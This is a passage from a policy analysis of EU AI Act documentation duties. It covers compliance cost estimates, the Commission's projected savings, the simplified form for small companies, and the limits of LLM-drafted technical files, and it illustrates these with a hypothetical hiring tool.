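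The gap between €10,000 and €400,000 has a different cause, which is the cost of setting up a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller included this cost, which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff left it out because they assumed that most companies that make AI already have such a system, and said that counting it would be "misleading". A medical device maker should already have one, but a start-up with 12 employees and one hiring tool may not, so the Commission's figure could be far too low for the start-up.

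The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites more recent figures from the German AI Association, an industry body: €300,000 a year in operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. The seller of version 4.0 could ignore the certification figure, since the Act requires it to check its hiring software itself.

For the largest developers, cost is a weak objection to documentation. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with even the strictest rules then under discussion for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model. The Future Society used this result to argue for stricter rules, and the final law differs from the version it analysed. But the estimate would have to be far too low for documentation to be a serious expense for these companies.

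Some cost figures circulate as official estimates, although their origin is unclear. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. *Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs* (Młodawski and Wolniak) attributes to it a first-year estimate of €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees. Neither range matches the Commission's 2025 document. The higher range would be plausible if it included a new quality management system, but a start-up needs to know whether it does in order to plan its budget.

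### How much will simpler documentation save?

The European Commission expected its 2025 proposal to save between €297 million and €433 million a year, including €2.5 million from simplified documentation. eeNews Europe put the documentation saving at €225 million, apparently by adding €222.75 million from a different measure, which would have ended companies' duty to make sure their staff know enough about AI.

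| Proposed change | Expected saving per year | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure AI literacy | €222.75 million | Kept a softer duty |
| Delay the high-risk rules until standards or other support are ready | €68–204 million | Set fixed later dates |
| Move some supervision to the AI Office | €3.7 million, for public authorities | Adopted a version with exceptions |
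| Extend simplified documentation to somewhat larger companies | €2.5 million | Adopted |
| Stop registering exempt systems | €148,500 | Kept registration with a shorter entry |

Even the €2.5 million looks too high. The Commission assumed that a simplified file would cut the €8,000 by a quarter, saving €2,000 for each of 1,250 "small mid-caps", companies just too large to count as small or medium-sized. It started from 38,000 such companies in the EU and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the Act's requirements affect 10% of those developers. Multiplying these figures gives about 520 companies, not 1,250, and a saving of about €1 million, so the Commission seems to have left out the 41%.

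The estimate for the delay may be too low. It comes from a survey in which companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early were asked how much more they would spend without harmonised standards. The published percentages imply that only 15 or 30 companies answered this question. The Commission reported an average increase of 34%, but it appears to have counted the 40% who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57%.

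The largest saving depends on the Commission's guess that the AI literacy duty costs an average company up to €1,000 a year. Much of that saving may never materialise, because the adopted text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, still requires companies to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026) calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that negative effects could outweigh the savings. For example, the Commission counts the €2,000 a company saves on its file, but not the time an assessor might spend asking for what the shorter file omits.

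### Who may use the simplified form?

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) have fewer than 250 employees. The Commission originally defined small mid-caps as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* reports a provisional agreement to raise the employee limit to 1,000 in a separate package of laws. The AI Act takes its definition of small mid-caps from a 2025 recommendation, so the higher limit wouldn't necessarily apply to AI documentation.

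Under the amended Article 11, SMEs and small mid-caps may provide the information in Annex IV "in a simplified manner". A company that does so must use the Commission's form, which notified bodies must accept. The article sets no deadline for creating the form and doesn't specify how much detail it may leave out. The file must still contain all the elements of Annex IV, so the form can shorten entries but shouldn't remove any.

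A notified body that finds the simplified file insufficient can still request further evidence or tests under Annex VII. The seller of version 4.0 has no notified body, so what the form requires matters more. If it requires results by age group and the number of people in each, the company has to report that the tool put only 80% of qualified applicants over 50 in a top 20. The company could report only the overall figure of 88% if the form just requires a summary of performance.

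Quality management under Article 17 can also vary with the size of the company. In a company of 12, a single page might name the person who approves each release and the tests that person must read. A company of 700 might need separate procedures for several departments. In both cases, an assessor should be able to see who approved each release and what evidence that person had seen.

### Should the size of the company matter?

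Fixed costs are the best argument for letting smaller companies write less. A €10,000 bill is 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns €1 million, but 0.01% for one that earns €100 million. If both also had to spend €200,000 on a quality management system, that would take another 20% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.2% of the larger one's. Some small companies might abandon a useful product, leaving the market to larger competitors whose products are no safer.

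In *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), the European AI Forum, an industry group, lists duplicate documentation and assessments among the burdens that fall disproportionately on start-ups and SMEs. In *Simplification measures to save EU businesses €400 million annually* (2025), the European Commission says it included small mid-caps in the relief because companies face a sharp increase in obligations when they pass 250 employees, which can discourage them from growing. Extending relief to larger companies only moves that increase to a higher size threshold.

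The main objection is that the harm software causes depends little on how many people made it. Suppose a company with 12 employees sells version 4.0 to large employers, and 100,000 qualified people apply through it each year, 20,000 of them over 50. The tool would leave 4,000 of these older applicants out of the top 20, compared with 2,000 if it treated them as well as younger ones. The company's small size does not reduce the harm to those extra 2,000 people. A small company may even need closer checking, since it is less likely to have a second person who can review the tests.

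Medical device law offers a different kind of relief, based on how risky and new the product is. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a working document on reforming that law, finds that the demands for clinical evidence are disproportionate for lower-risk devices and well-established technologies. Relaxing them for those products would help many small companies, because 90% of the EU's more than 38,000 manufacturers in this sector are SMEs. A small company that made a dangerous new device would still have to meet the full demands.

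Industry's arguments for reducing documentation often apply to large companies as well as small ones. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a technology trade association, calls for lawmakers to remove several duties "where they add burden without improving safety". If a duty doesn't improve safety, large companies shouldn't have to carry it out either. If two laws require the same risk assessment, accepting one document for both would help companies of every size.

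Small companies also seem to need clearer rules more than shorter forms. When the European Commission asked a panel of SMEs about their difficulties with the Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and which rules apply, 18% named access to standards, guidance or other tools, 12% named limited resources, and 8% named bureaucracy or duplication. A completed sample file for hiring software would address the first two problems better than letting companies write fewer pages.

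It is therefore reasonable to let small companies present their evidence more simply, but not to let them provide weaker evidence. A small company could use short entries, leave out organisation charts and get free help with templates. It should still have to record where its data came from, keep individual test results and report errors by group. If it can't afford a large enough test, a public subsidy would be better than an exemption, which would expose applicants to errors that the test might have found.

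### Can software write the file?

Developers' tools already produce some of the necessary records. Version-control software stores each change to the code with its author and date, and a test program can save every result as it runs. These records take little extra work and don't depend on anyone's memory.

Młodawski and Wolniak propose keeping the whole technical file alongside the code. A developer first answers a short questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and users. A language model turns the answers into a draft and marks passages "VERIFY" where its confidence is low. An expert then corrects and approves the text. A program blocks each release unless every applicable item in Annex IV has an entry, any omission has a one-sentence justification, and no "VERIFY" marks remain. Developers must also complete a checklist when they change the code, so the file is less likely to become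 outdated.

This is a sensible design, but there is little evidence yet that it saves money. Młodawski and Wolniak interviewed five Polish start-ups and illustrated the method with an imaginary lender whose first file was 17 pages long, but they did not measure the time saved or the accuracy of the drafts. They also warn that the method may not be enough on its own for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools, and that using an outside language model can expose confidential information.

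The automatic check also can't detect a false statement. The model might write, "Testing showed no meaningful difference between age groups," when nobody has run such a test. The entry would be complete, and if the model was confident, it would have no "VERIFY" mark. Only the expert can catch the mistake, and a busy expert may well approve a plausible paragraph. People can write false entries too, but a language model can fill every heading with fluent text in minutes, so a complete file becomes weaker evidence that anyone did the work it describes.

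A stricter check would require a saved test result for every performance claim. The testing program could insert figures such as "160 of 200" from its output, so that no employee or language model has to retype them. The release would stop if a statement about age groups had no result attached.

Companies already use AI for regulatory work on medical devices. RAPS's *Experts*, a report from a November 2026 conference of regulatory professionals in Barcelona, says specialised tools save time and money but have significant limitations, so experts must stay in control. Notified bodies also use AI, according to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*. If one model writes a file and a similar model checks it, both may make the same mistakes, in which case the second model's approval adds little.

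Automated reading can also fail in simple ways. For example, the program Erfan and colleagues used found no performance metrics for any of the Hugging Face models it examined. An assessor could test a checking tool by planting 50 errors in finished files, such as results from the wrong version, and counting how many the tool finds and how many correct entries it flags.

### Does writing the file improve the system?

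The cost estimates don't include the benefit of finding faults while preparing the file. For example, the developers of the emotion recognition software discovered low confidence scores during self-certification. But they found this fault through testing, which they might have done even if they weren't seeking a certificate. To measure the effect of documentation, researchers would have to compare similar teams that are and aren't required to produce it.

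Młodawski and Wolniak cite research in which building risk management into the release process improved the detection of defects. This also supports testing more than it supports writing documentation. They also cite surveys in which small companies put off such work until late in development, when changes cost more. A start-up that checks in the first month whether its training data includes enough older applicants can still collect more. If it checks the week before release, it may have to delay the release or sell the tool as it is.

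The benefit doesn't have to be large to justify the cost. Suppose the seller of version 4.0 spent €8,000 on its file, and the results by age group led it to halve the gap. Of the 20,000 qualified applicants over 50 in the example, another 1,000 would reach a top 20 each year. That would cost €8 per additional applicant in the first year, plus the cost of the repair. The company would pay, but the applicants would get most of the benefit, so a company that counts only its own costs will tend to write too little.
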